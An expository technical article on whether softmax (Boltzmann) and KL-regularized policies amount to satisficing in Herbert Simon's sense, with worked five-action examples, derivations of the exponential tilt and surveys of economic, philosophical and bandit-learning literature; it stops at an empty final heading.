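# Soft maximization and satisficing in Boltzmann and KL-regularized policies

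## Softmax policies and the argument that they do not satisfice

A softmax policy, also called a Boltzmann policy, chooses actions at random, with better actions more likely to be chosen. A KL-regularized policy does the same, but it starts from an existing pattern of behaviour and shifts it towards better actions without abandoning it. Because neither rule always picks the best action, some researchers describe both as satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. The objection is that neither rule defines what counts as good enough, so the behaviour amounts to maximization with noise or with a penalty for departing from the existing behaviour.

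### Rewards, policies and inverse temperature

A reward function gives each action a a number r(a), and higher numbers stand for better actions. A policy π gives each available action a probability π(a), and the probabilities add up to one. A pure maximizer's policy puts all the probability on the action with the highest reward. A softmax policy spreads it out:

π(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ_b exp(β r(b))

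The numerator is the weight of action a, and the denominator is the sum of the weights of all the actions, which makes the result a probability. The parameter β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly reward shifts the policy. The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability of finding a system in a state of a given energy. A system moves among many states at high temperature and stays near its lowest energy when cold.

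Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes the denominator:

π(a) / π(b) = exp(β (r(a) − r(b)))

The odds between two actions thus depend only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 100 to every reward leaves these odds unchanged, and so does adding a third action. The second property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is nearly enough to determine the softmax. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, considers any choice rule for three or more actions in which the odds depend only on reward differences and the better action always has the higher probability. The odds of a over b, times the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c. Odds therefore multiply when reward differences add, and the only increasing function with that property is the exponential.

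β means little on its own, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. This is why Pitis calls any claim about the right temperature "vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

### The reference policy and the KL-regularized objective

At β = 0 the softmax treats all actions alike. That is a poor starting point when most of the available actions are useless, as most strings of words are useless as answers to a question. The more general rule starts from a reference policy π0, which may already favour some actions, and multiplies its probabilities by the same exponential weights:

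π_β(a) = π0(a) exp(β r(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ_b π0(b) exp(β r(b))

This is the exponential tilt of π0, and the Boltzmann policy is the case in which π0 is uniform.

The tilt is also the solution of an optimization problem, and much of the dispute turns on how to read that fact. Stating the problem takes a measure of how far a policy has moved from the reference. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

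KL(π‖π0) = Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a) / π0(a))

It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π gives any probability to an action that π0 rules out. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit. The KL-regularized objective is expected reward minus a charge for this divergence:

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖π0)

The penalty for moving π away from π0 shrinks as β grows. When π0 is uniform, the divergence equals a constant minus the entropy of π (a measure of how evenly π spreads its probability), so penalizing divergence amounts to rewarding entropy.

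Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a short proof that the tilt is the unique maximizer of J. Taking logarithms in the definition of the tilt and solving for the reward gives

r(a) = (1/β) (ln π_β(a) − ln π0(a) + ln Z)

Putting this expression for r(a) into J makes the terms in ln π0(a) cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π_β)

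The first term is the same for every policy. The second subtracts the policy's divergence from the tilt π_β, divided by β, which is zero when π = π_β and positive otherwise. So the tilt scores (1/β) ln Z, and every other policy scores less.

At β = 0 every exponential weight equals one, so the tilted policy is π0. As β goes to infinity, the odds of a better action over a worse one grow without limit, and all the probability goes to the best action that π0 allows (if several tie for best, they share it in their π0 proportions). Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe the first case as an actor without resources, who acts on prior habit, and the second as the perfectly rational actor of standard decision theory. They also allow β to be negative, which makes the rule favour worse actions and, as β goes to minus infinity,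 always take the worst.

Softmax is the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) notes that psychologists and economists also use it widely to model human decisions. In the fine-tuning of language models, an action is a whole response, and the reference policy is usually the supervised fine-tuned model (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The reward comes either from a model of human preferences or from a check that the answer is correct, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same objective for both.

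For language models, though, the tilt is an idealization, because real training algorithms only approximate the objective. Dandapanthula and colleagues present the assumption that training ends at the exact tilt as a simplification. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the tilt without training by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweighting them by the exponential of β times reward. Many language-model papers instead write β for the coefficient of the KL term, which is 1/β here, so a high β in those papers means a policy that stays close to its reference.

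### An example with five actions

Suppose there are five actions with rewards 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a uniform reference policy, and β = ln 2. Since exp(ln 2) = 2, each extra point of reward doubles an action's weight. The weights add up to 31.

| Reward | Reference probability | Weight | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/31 (3%) |
| 1 | 1/5 | 2 | 2/31 (6%) |
| 2 | 1/5 | 4 | 4/31 (13%) |
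| 3 | 1/5 | 8 | 8/31 (26%) |
| 4 | 1/5 | 16 | 16/31 (52%) |

The softmax policy has a mean reward of 98/31, or about 3.16, compared with 2 for the reference policy and 4 for a pure maximizer. It chooses the best action a little more than half the time.

At β = ln 2, the KL-regularized objective subtracts one point of reward for each bit of divergence from the reference policy.

| Policy | Mean reward | Divergence from reference (bits) | Objective J |
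|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (uniform) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Softmax, β = ln 2 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 2.63 |
| Always the best action | 4.00 | 2.32 | 1.68 |

Under this objective, always taking the best action scores lower than keeping the reference policy. Gaining the first 1.16 points of mean reward requires about half a bit of divergence from the reference, while gaining the last 0.84 points requires another 1.79 bits.

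Raising β makes the policy favor higher-reward actions more strongly. At β = 2 ln 2, each additional point of reward multiplies an action's weight by four, the best action has probability 0.75, and the mean reward is 3.67. At β = 4 ln 2, that probability is 0.94 and the mean reward is 3.93. The mean never falls as β rises, and Pitis proves the corresponding result for decisions that unfold over many steps. Further increases in β always raise the mean unless the policy already chooses the best action every time.

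### The argument against calling this satisficing

The case against the label has four premises.

1. Satisficing needs an aspiration level, a reward τ that decides which options are acceptable.
2. A softmax policy has no such level.
3. A satisficer does not favour the better of two acceptable options.
4. A softmax policy always does.

Therefore a softmax policy does not satisfice, and its moderation may be only noise around maximization.

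Requiring an aspiration level follows ordinary usage in the technical literature. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the standard definition of satisficing as a search that stops when it finds an action whose value is above the level. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, distinguish satisficing from maximization by its target. A maximizer aims for the single best option, while a satisficer aims for a range of acceptable outcomes and changes its behaviour once it reaches that range. The paper adds that satisficing "is not merely a cheaper approximation to optimization", which is close to what the critic of the softmax label wants to show.

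The softmax formula contains a reward function, a reference policy and β, but no aspiration level, meaning a particular reward at which the rule starts to treat options differently. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can change which actions a satisficer accepts. With τ = 3, a satisficer accepts two of the five actions above and rejects three. If every reward rises by 100 and τ stays at 3, all five become acceptable. A level can be added to the softmax. Shinriki and colleagues cite a variant called Softsatisficing, which adjusts the inverse temperature separately for each action by borrowing from a learning rule that has an aspiration level. But the level in that variant comes from the borrowed rule. Anyone who calls the plain softmax satisficing would have to find a level in its own formula, where β is the only free parameter.

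The five actions also show how satisficing and softmax policies treat acceptable options differently. Suppose the satisficer draws actions at random from the uniform reference and takes the first with a reward of at least 3. It then chooses the actions worth 3 and 4 with probability one half each. The softmax policy is twice as likely to choose the action worth 4 as the action worth 3, regardless of where the threshold is set. Pitis counts this preference for the better action among the axioms behind the softmax and calls it "a minimal rationality condition".

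This simple satisficer is indifferent among acceptable options, but not every rule called satisficing is. The satisficing policy tested in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* explores at random while no action's average reward exceeds the level, and switches to the greedy choice once some action's does. If the agent already knows of two acceptable actions, it takes the better one. The third premise is therefore the least secure of the four as a claim about satisficing in general.

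The claim that a softmax policy always favours the better option is strictly true only with a uniform reference. For a tilt, the odds are

π_β(a) / π_β(b) = (π0(a) / π0(b)) × exp(β (r(a) − r(b)))

and a reference that leans the other way can cancel the effect of reward. Suppose π0 gave the five actions probabilities 16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31 and 1/31, with the worst action the most likely. Tilting by β = ln 2 would then make all five equally likely. What holds for every tilt with β above zero is that it raises the odds of the better action compared with what they were under the reference. In this case the best action goes from 1/31 to 1/5 and the worst falls from 16/31 to 1/5. That is enough for the critic, since a rule indifferent among acceptable options would leave their odds where the reference put them.

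The argument has two independent lines of reasoning, and anyone who wants to call the softmax a satisficer has to answer both. If satisficing requires an aspiration level and the softmax has none, then the softmax does not satisfice, regardless of how a satisficer ranks acceptable options. The same conclusion follows if a satisficer must be indifferent among acceptable options and the softmax is not, even if someone finds an aspiration level implicit in β.

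The further remark about noise is less well supported. A policy that does not satisfice need not be a failed attempt to maximize reward. As derived above, the same probabilities exactly optimize a different objective, which penalizes departures from π0. The formula alone does not determine whether a given agent is maximizing reward noisily or optimizing this penalized objective exactly.

Several authors reject the conclusion that softmax policies do not satisfice. Ortega and Braun interpret the tilt as a form of satisficing, and they kept that vocabulary in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), a later paper with three co-authors. Jeon and colleagues go further and call Boltzmann rationality equivalent to bounded rationality, "as in satisficing".

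## What satisficing requires

Whether a softmax policy satisfices depends on what satisficing requires, and Simon's account only partly matches the critic's premises. Simon requires a threshold for what counts as good enough, but his satisficer can prefer the better of two acceptable options.

### Simon's account

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out to replace the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows the alternatives, can rank every outcome and computes which choice ranks highest. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. His replacement starts from a payoff function with only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A person selling a house might consider any price of at least $15,000 satisfactory and anything less unsatisfactory, which makes $15,000 their aspiration level.

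The agent then examines alternatives one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without worrying whether another move also forces mate. Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions, where sixteen moves, eight by each player, would allow about 10^24 variations. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each position because he was looking for a good move instead of the best one.

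The aspiration level also changes, rising when the agent finds satisfactory alternatives easily and falling when it has trouble finding any. Simon called this a "vague principle" and left its exact form open. These changes narrow the choice to a few alternatives while ensuring that at least one eventually qualifies. An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can also consider more alternatives, and the more it does this instead of lowering its level, the more persistent it is in Simon's terms.

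Simon did not name this behaviour in his 1955 paper. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) trace the term to his 1956 follow-up, where he showed how an organism with very limited cognitive abilities could survive by satisficing. They summarize the basic model as an agent that sets a level, searches until an alternative meets it, and adjusts the level if none does within a fixed period.

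### The hard satisficer on five actions

The simplest version, the hard satisficer, keeps the level τ fixed and takes the first acceptable option it draws from π0. On the five actions, with a uniform reference and τ = 2, each draw has a 3/5 chance of being acceptable. The agent ends with a particular acceptable action a if it draws a at once, or rejects one draw and then draws a, and so on:

π(a) = 1/5 + (2/5)(1/5) + (2/5)²(1/5) + … = (1/5) / (3/5) = 1/3

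The actions worth 2, 3 and 4 therefore each have probability one third, and the mean reward is 3. For any reference policy π0, an acceptable action a has probability π0(a) divided by the total probability that π0 gives to acceptable actions, so these actions keep the same relative probabilities as under π0.

| Level τ | Actions it may choose | Mean reward | Average number of draws | Divergence from reference (bits) |
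|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 1.67 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 2.50 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 5.00 | 2.32 |

At τ = 4 the hard satisficer chooses as a maximizer would. At τ = 5 it searches forever, a problem that Simon's falling level solves. A satisficer therefore need not be moderate. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, gives the example of a person whose goal is to be a millionaire by thirty. This person may well be a satisficer with a wildly immoderate idea of what is satisfactory.

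### Four conditions

Discussions of satisficing often conflate four conditions: a standard for what is good enough, a rule for stopping a search, indifference among acceptable options, and a standard that does not refer to the best option.

The standard of good enough is the hardest requirement to drop. Artinger and colleagues did find a usage without it, in which any decision rule that does not optimize counts as satisficing. They could not find this sense in Simon's early writings. It appeared later, once the word had come to stand for his whole critique of rational choice theory. Under this usage, even choosing at random would be satisficing, so the label is too broad to settle anything about the softmax. Their own definition requires both an aspiration level and search. It excludes the investment rule 1/N, which splits money equally among N assets, because that rule involves neither.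 A rule can therefore fail to maximize without satisficing, so evidence that a softmax policy does not maximize reward would not show that it satisfices.

Schmidtz makes the stopping rule central. A satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough, while an optimizer keeps looking until the line ends or time runs out. But Simon also described a version with no sequence of options. In linear programming, a planner can require the payoff to exceed some amount instead of maximizing it, which adds one more inequality for the plan to satisfy. Artinger and colleagues likewise report many models that have an aspiration level but no search. They call this a widespread interpretation of the term, even though their own definition also requires search.

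The choice probabilities cannot show whether an agent searched. An agent that lists all five actions, crosses out those worth 0 and 1, and picks at random from the rest chooses each remaining action with probability one third, just as the hard satisficer does. Search explains why an agent would settle for good enough, since settling saves it from examining every option, but an agent can also use a level to sort options without searching.

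Satisficing does not require indifference among acceptable options, judging by Simon's own example of a house seller. He considered the objection that the seller may find both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory and still prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that the two offers may not arrive together, so the seller may have to accept or reject one before seeing the other. When several offers arrive on the same day, Simon's seller takes the highest, provided it exceeds the acceptance price.

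The same rule applies to the five actions. The agent draws two at a time from the uniform reference, with repeats allowed, and keeps the better one if it is worth at least 2. Otherwise it draws a new pair. This agent chooses the actions worth 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 5/21, 7/21 and 9/21. The mean value is 67/21, or about 3.19, slightly above the 3.16 of the softmax policy at β = ln 2. An agent that drew ten at a time would choose the best action 89% of the time.

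The critic's premise of indifference is therefore false as a general claim. Simon's seller gives up further search. Artinger and colleagues note that Simon later preferred to summarize the idea as "best so far" rather than "good enough", and that people in search experiments generally choose the best alternative they have examined. The softmax policy differs at the low end of the scale, where it chooses one of the actions worth 0 and 1 about 10% of the time, while the agent that draws pairs never chooses either.

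The remaining condition is that the standard must not depend on the best available option. An epsilon-optimal agent fails this condition because it accepts any option within some distance ε of the best. If the best action is worth 4 and ε = 2, it accepts the actions worth 2, 3 and 4, just as a satisficer with τ = 2 does. If an action worth 10 becomes available, the epsilon-optimal agent accepts only that one, while the satisficer accepts it along with the earlier three. Adding a constant to every reward can also change what a satisficer accepts, but not what an epsilon-optimal agent accepts.

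This weakens one argument against the softmax. Such a constant does not change the softmax either, but anyone who counts epsilon-optimality as satisficing cannot disqualify the softmax for that reason. The objection that the softmax has no cutoff still applies.

Epsilon-optimality can reasonably be excluded because the agent must know how good the best option is before it can tell what is acceptable, and Simon wanted to spare it that knowledge. But a satisficing level can still depend on the available options, since Simon's own level responds to what the agent finds. The secretary problem is a borderline case. Candidates arrive in random order, and the employer wants to hire the best but cannot go back to an earlier one. The optimal strategy is to pass over the first 37% and then take the first candidate who is better than all of them. Artinger and colleagues call this satisficing, with the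 best of the early candidates as the aspiration level, even though the aim is to find the best. The employer can apply that level without knowing how good the best candidate overall is, and satisficing seems to require no more than this.

All these levels are minimums, and a minimum never forbids maximizing. An agent that must get an expected reward of at least 3 from the five actions can take the action worth 4 every time, but an agent that must get exactly 3 cannot. An exact target is feasible whenever it lies between the lowest and highest expected rewards available, because the agent can mix the two extremes. Here it could take the action worth 4 with probability 3/4 and the action worth 0 with probability 1/4. Hitting an exact average therefore does not keep an agent away from extreme actions unless it deliberately chooses intermediate ones.

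### Is satisficing just maximizing with search costs?

Economists can treat satisficing as ordinary maximization that takes into account the time and effort of searching. A maximizer that counts these will also stop before it has seen every option.

The strength of the charge depends on what the agent knows. Artinger and colleagues distinguish two research traditions that both began with Simon's 1955 paper, though researchers in each largely ignore the other. In one, researchers study risk, where the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Their models that don't include search usually add an aspiration level to expected utility theory. Satisficing then looks like a mistake, because the agent treats options of different quality as equal. An agent that already knows the rewards of all five actions is in this position.

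The other tradition studies uncertainty, where nobody can list all the possible outcomes in advance, and problems too large to compute the best answer. Its researchers observe the rules people use and test them against more complex methods on new data. Used-car dealers, for example, set a high price and lower it at fixed intervals until the car sells. A rule used in marketing predicts that customers will buy again if their last purchase was recent enough, and across 60 datasets it predicted future events better than logistic regression and random forests. Artinger and colleagues attribute such results to the trade-off between bias and variance. A complex model has many parameters, and estimates of them are unreliable when data are limited. A simple rule may be systematically wrong and still predict better because it has little to estimate.

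The objection about search costs belongs to the study of risk, and Simon himself gave the first model of it. In an appendix, he supposed that the house seller knows the probabilities of future offers. The best acceptance price today is then the expected sale price if the seller turns down today's offers and sets later acceptance prices optimally. Artinger and colleagues credit the economist George Stigler with popularizing the subject in 1961, when he emphasized optimal search. A common finding in later work is that the optimal searcher continues until an option meets a fixed threshold, as a hard satisficer does.

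Suppose that, in the example with five actions, each draw reduces the reward by one point. The mean reward minus the average number of draws is then 1.00 for τ = 0, 1.25 for τ = 1, 1.33 for τ = 2, 1.00 for τ = 3 and −1.00 for τ = 4. The best level is 2, as it is for any deduction between 0.6 and 1.2 points per draw. Someone who watched only the choices could not tell a satisficer with τ = 2 from a maximizer that loses one point per draw.

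Schmidtz replies that the two agents stop for different reasons and need different information. The cost-conscious maximizer compares the cost of another draw with the expected gain from it. If it holds an action worth 2, it has a 2/5 chance of drawing a better one, with an average gain of 1.5 points. The expected gain is 0.6, less than the cost of 1, so it stops. The satisficer stops because 2 meets its level. If the cost fell to 0.1, the maximizer would keep drawing until it found the action worth 4, while a satisficer with a fixed level would still accept 2. Changing the cost distinguishes the two agents less clearly when the satisficer's level adjusts, because a lower search cost makes good options easier to find, and on Simon's principle the level would then rise too.

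Simon replied that a seller needs nearly complete information about the probabilities of offers in every later period to set the optimal price. A seller without that information, content with a "more bumbling kind of rationality", starts with a high price and adjusts it after watching the offers. One could still rank agents by whether they searched for the optimal length of time, but Simon thought that agents generally know neither the search costs nor how to weigh them against the payoff.

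A maximizer that accounts for all its time and effort also faces a regress. Finding the optimal stopping point uses some of both, so it has to decide how long to spend on that calculation, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Schmidtz makes the related point that working out exactly when to stop comparing toothpaste brands may take information that is not worth gathering just to choose a toothpaste.

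The charge therefore holds for the satisficer's choices when the distribution of options is known, since a maximizer with some search cost will often make the same ones. But it does not hold for how the satisficer decides, which is what Simon was modeling.

### Is choosing less than the best rational for its own sake?

Settling for less than the best can be justified because it saves the effort of searching further. Philosophers have asked whether settling can be rational without any such saving. The usual answer, which Slote calls the instrumental conception of satisficing, is that seeking less than the best is rational only in cases such as when maximizing is impossible or when settling in one area serves an overall optimum. The alternative is that satisficing is sometimes rational in its own right.

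Schmidtz defends an instrumental view of satisficing. He finds it hard to see why someone with a complete ranking of the options would choose a lower one. But a person looking for a house has other things to do, and their life as a whole may go better if they take a satisfactory house and stop searching. According to Metapsychology's review of the 2004 collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Schmidtz, Michael Byron, James Dreier and Jan Narveson all deny that satisficing can be rational for its own sake. *We Are Optimizers* also considers the case for genuine satisficing very weak when the options are already known, and more plausible when the agent has to look for them.

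In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker isolates the disputed case by assuming that an agent knows all its options and how they rank. Tucker compares two such agents, Mary and Suzy, who both choose less than the best. Mary wants as much of some good as she can get, but the best option would conflict with something else she cares about, such as respecting someone's rights. Suzy has no competing concern and wants only enough of the good, for its own sake, so an option that provides enough gives her what she wants. Tucker reserves the term satisficing for Suzy's case.

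Tucker argues that most published defences of satisficing support only Mary. They appeal to duties to one's family, to goods that cannot be compared on one scale, to rights, or to cases with no best option, such as a genie who offers any level of well-being one requests. Tucker puts Dreier's defence in this group and considers Slote's 1989 book much closer to defending Mary than Suzy.

The main objection to Suzy's choice is that a better option always gives some reason to choose it, and a person who has such a reason may choose something worse only if another consideration weighs against the better option. Suzy has no such consideration, so on this view her choice is inappropriate. Tucker argues that this objection and the two other most prominent ones fail, but also finds no good positive argument for Suzy's choice, and calls the result a stalemate.

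On this distinction, a KL-regularized policy resembles Mary's choice. If the regularized objective describes what the agent cares about, the agent wants more reward but gives some up because moving away from π0 is penalized. A hard satisficer that knows all five rewards and still takes the action worth 2 resembles Suzy, provided it has no further purpose in doing so. The KL-regularized policy therefore doesn't satisfice in Tucker's narrow sense, whether or not β can be read as an aspiration level. Tucker does allow readers to call Mary's choice a type of satisficing. In that broader sense the KL-regularized policy would satisfice, but so would any agent that trades one good against another.

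### When the aspiration level adjusts

The difference between satisficing and maximizing can also disappear over time. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses from the same finite set of actions without knowing how their payoffs are distributed. The agent scores each action by summing the payoff minus its current aspiration level H over every time it chose that action, so an untried action scores zero. It always takes the action with the highest score, so it sticks with actions that have beaten H and tries a new one, if any remain, when every action it has tried has fallen short.

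Two properties of the level matter. It is realistic if it moves towards the best average payoff so far:

new H = α × (old H) + (1 − α) × (best average payoff so far), with α between 0 and 1

The aspiration level is ambitious if it starts very high, or if the agent occasionally sets it above the best average payoff so far. These increases must never end, but they must become rare enough that their share of all periods goes to zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that if the level is realistic and is raised in this way, then from any starting level, the share of choices going to the actions with the highest expected payoff tends to 1 with probability 1. If the level starts high but is not raised in this way, the same result holds with a probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the level starts high enough for the payoffs in question.

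The five actions show why the agent needs both properties. Suppose each action always pays its stated reward and H stays at 10. No action is satisfactory, and each time the agent chooses one, that action's score falls by its shortfall from 10, so the agent keeps switching. In the long run it chooses each action in proportion to 1/(10 − r), which gives the worst action 15% of the choices and the best 26%. The agent thus favours better actions by degrees, somewhat as a softmax policy does. If H instead falls towards 4, the best action's shortfall approaches zero and its share of the choices approaches 100%. Without ambition the agent can get stuck. If H starts at 1 and the agent tries the action worth 2 first, it is satisfied, H rises towards 2, and it never tries anything else.

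Whether an agent satisfices therefore cannot depend only on its long-run choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent has no beliefs about payoffs and never sets out to find the best action, yet in the long run it chooses like a maximizer. The theorems assume a finite set of actions and a problem that repeats in the same form. With infinitely many unrelated actions and a high aspiration level, the agent would keep trying new actions indefinitely. The theorems also do not apply to a hard satisficer with τ fixed at 2, whose mean reward on the five actions stays at 3 however long it runs.

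## Whether the inverse temperature acts as an aspiration level

The critic's case against the softmax relies on the claim that it has no aspiration level. A defender can reply that β implicitly encodes one. If an agent requires a certain amount of reward and otherwise changes its behaviour as little as possible, that amount determines its β.

### Deriving the softmax from a required reward

Jeon and colleagues set out to justify the Boltzmann policy as a model of people who give feedback to robots. They start from Simon's satisficer and require the person's expected reward to equal the maximum minus ε, the person's average error. Many policies meet this condition. On the five actions with ε = 1, a person could take the action worth 3 every time, or take the action worth 4 three times out of four and the action worth 0 otherwise. Jeon and colleagues select the policy with the most entropy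 to avoid assuming anything more about the person.

That policy is the softmax. The expression for J derived earlier shows why, after multiplying by β and rearranging. For every policy π,

KL(π‖π0) = β E_π[r] − ln Z + KL(π‖π_β)

where E_π[r] is the mean reward under π. Choose β so that the tilt π_β has the required mean. All policies with that mean then share the same first two terms, so the one closest to π0 is the one whose last term is zero, which is π_β itself. When π0 is uniform, being closest to it means having the most entropy.

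The mean rises with β whenever the rewards differ, so each ε corresponds to exactly one β. On the five actions the correspondence is as follows, with the top and bottom rows as limits:

| Average error ε | Mean reward | β | Probability of best action | Probability of worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | ∞ | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.57 | 46% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | −0.57 | 5% | 46% |
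| 4 | 0 | −∞ | 0% | 100% |

Jeon and colleagues call satisficing and Boltzmann rationality equivalent because of this one-to-one match. If they are right, the softmax formula has no separate symbol for an aspiration level because β already serves as one.

### Satisficing to save information

Research on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and learns their rewards only by trying them, also supports the defender. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, consider a huge number K of actions, each with a fixed reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. After t periods, no method has more than a t/K chance of having tried the best action. But an agent that tries them in order can expect to find one worth at least 1 − ε within about 1/ε periods, however large K is.

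Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best one given what the agent knows. With infinitely many actions, a better one always remains untried, so the method never repeats an action. Russo and Van Roy's alternative keeps repeating the first action it finds that is worth at least 1 − ε. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per period, Thompson sampling loses 50 points in total compared with always taking the best action, while the alternative loses at most 10 when ε is 0.1.

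The saving comes from needing less information. Identifying the best of a million actions takes about 20 bits, while identifying the first action within 0.1 of the best takes about 4.7 bits, even as the number of actions grows without limit. Russo and Van Roy generalize this by seeking the policy that uses the least information about the environment while falling short of the best action by at most D on average. This is a problem in rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's account of how far one can compress a message while keeping the average error tolerable.

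In a follow-up, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, replace the limit D with a penalty. Their agent minimizes the information it needs plus β times its expected squared shortfall. The solution has a familiar form:

p(a | e) ∝ q(a) exp(−β d(a, e))

Here e is a possible environment, d(a, e) is the squared shortfall of action a from the best action in e, and q(a) is the average probability of a across the environments the agent considers possible. The distribution p is an exponential tilt of q with −d in place of reward. The calculation also determines the reference q, alternating between updates to p and q until both converge.

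Arumugam and Van Roy write that β "subsumes the role of" D, which is almost exactly the defender's claim. In their experiments, the agent behaved much like a uniform random policy when β was near zero and like Thompson sampling when β was very large. At many values in between, it found a good but imperfect policy in less time than it needed to find the best one.

### Requiring a good average or a good choice

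Simon's condition applies to the option the agent takes. His house seller turns down any offer below $15,000, and would not accept $5,000 today even if $25,000 tomorrow would bring the average back up to $15,000. Jeon and colleagues also describe Simon's threshold as a test of the option, but their model applies it to expected reward. Russo and Van Roy use both versions. Their rule of settling for the first good action tests each action, while their general problem limits the average shortfall.

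To see how much this matters, suppose the agent wants to meet its aspiration while staying as close as possible to π0. If every choice must be worth at least τ, let A be the set of acceptable actions and π0(A) their total probability under π0. Any policy that chooses only from A satisfies

KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖π0(·|A)) − ln π0(A)

where π0(·|A) is π0 conditioned on an acceptable action. The last term is the same for all such policies, so the closest one is π0(·|A). This is how the hard satisficer chooses.

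If only the mean must be at least τ, an agent whose π0 already meets that requirement can keep it, and β is zero. Otherwise, β is the positive value at which the tilt has a mean of exactly τ. The identity above shows that any policy with a mean of at least τ has a divergence of at least βτ − ln Z, and only the tilt attains that minimum. So the hard satisficer and the softmax each solve a problem with an aspiration level, but the softmax has to reach it only on average.

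The uniform reference over the five actions already has a mean of 2, so no tilt is needed to reach a mean of at least 2. The agent keeps choosing uniformly at random, and 40% of the time it takes an action worth 0 or 1. The smallest β that gives a mean of at least 3 satisfies x⁴ = x² + 2x + 3, where x = exp(β), so x is about 1.76 and β about 0.57.

| Aspiration | Mean reward | Chance of a reward below τ | Divergence from reference (bits) |
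|---|---|---|---|
| Every choice at least 2 | 3.0 | 0% | 0.74 |
| Mean at least 2 | 2.0 | 40% | 0.00 |
| Every choice at least 3 | 3.5 | 0% | 1.32 |
| Mean at least 3 | 3.0 | 28% | 0.38 |

Two of these policies have a mean reward of 3. The hard satisficer with τ = 2 never takes the actions worth 0 and 1. The softmax takes them about 13% of the time but compensates by choosing the best action 46% of the time, compared with the satisficer's 33%. It reaches the same mean with about half the divergence. An agent that cares only about its average reward should prefer the softmax, but one that needs this particular choice to be good enough should not.

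In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) cover both solutions with a single theorem. They wanted to control a language model's output while changing the model as little as possible. For example, a user might require every text to be about sports and half of the texts to mention a female character. The solution is the original model conditioned on acceptable texts when a requirement applies to every text, and generally an exponential tilt when it applies to a proportion or an average. They find the tilt's coefficient by drawing texts from the original model, reweighting them, and adjusting the coefficient until the weighted average matches the target.

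The theorem also shows how a softmax can come close to hard satisficing. If the agent scores each option 1 when it is acceptable and 0 when it is not, as in Simon's two-valued payoff, then requiring every choice to be acceptable is the same as requiring an average score of 1. Tilting by this score instead of by the reward multiplies the odds of choosing an acceptable action by exp(β). With τ = 2, the chance of an acceptable choice among the five actions is 60% at β = 0, 75% at β = ln 2 and 99.6% at β = 5. As β goes to infinity, the policy becomes the hard satisficer's. But the aspiration level is part of the score, and β only sets how strictly the agent applies it.

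In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use the hard satisficer's distribution as a training target for language models that solve reasoning problems. They remove incorrect answers from the original model's distribution, keep the relative probabilities of the correct ones, and train the model to approximate the result. In theorem-proving tests in the proof language Lean, their method covered more of the problems than any earlier method they compared it with.

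A stronger version of the defence would be a guarantee about each choice, and Braun and Ortega (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, appear to offer one. They prove that a tilt's expected reward is within ε of the best, where

ε = (1/β) ln(1 / π0(best action))

Always taking the best action scores exactly the maximum reward minus ε on the KL-regularized objective. The tilt scores at least as much, and its mean reward is at least as high as its score, so its mean reward is within ε of the maximum. With M equally likely actions, ε is (ln M)/β, so a designer who picks ε can calculate a sufficient β.

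Braun and Ortega then make the stronger claim that, for a large enough β, "any decision taken yields a utility within epsilon of the optimum". This doesn't follow from the theorem, which bounds only the expected reward. For ε = 1 on the five actions, the formula gives β = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. The mean reward is then 3.75, above the guaranteed 3, but the policy still takes an action worth 0, 1 or 2 about 4% of the time. No finite β can reduce this to zero, because the softmax gives every action a positive probability.

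An aspiration sometimes concerns an average. A shop owner who makes hundreds of sales a month may need a certain total and not care about any single sale. The softmax meets this aspiration with the least change from π0. But the owner's aspiration level is the required average per sale, and β is only the setting that achieves it.

### Hitting the level exactly and measuring it from the best

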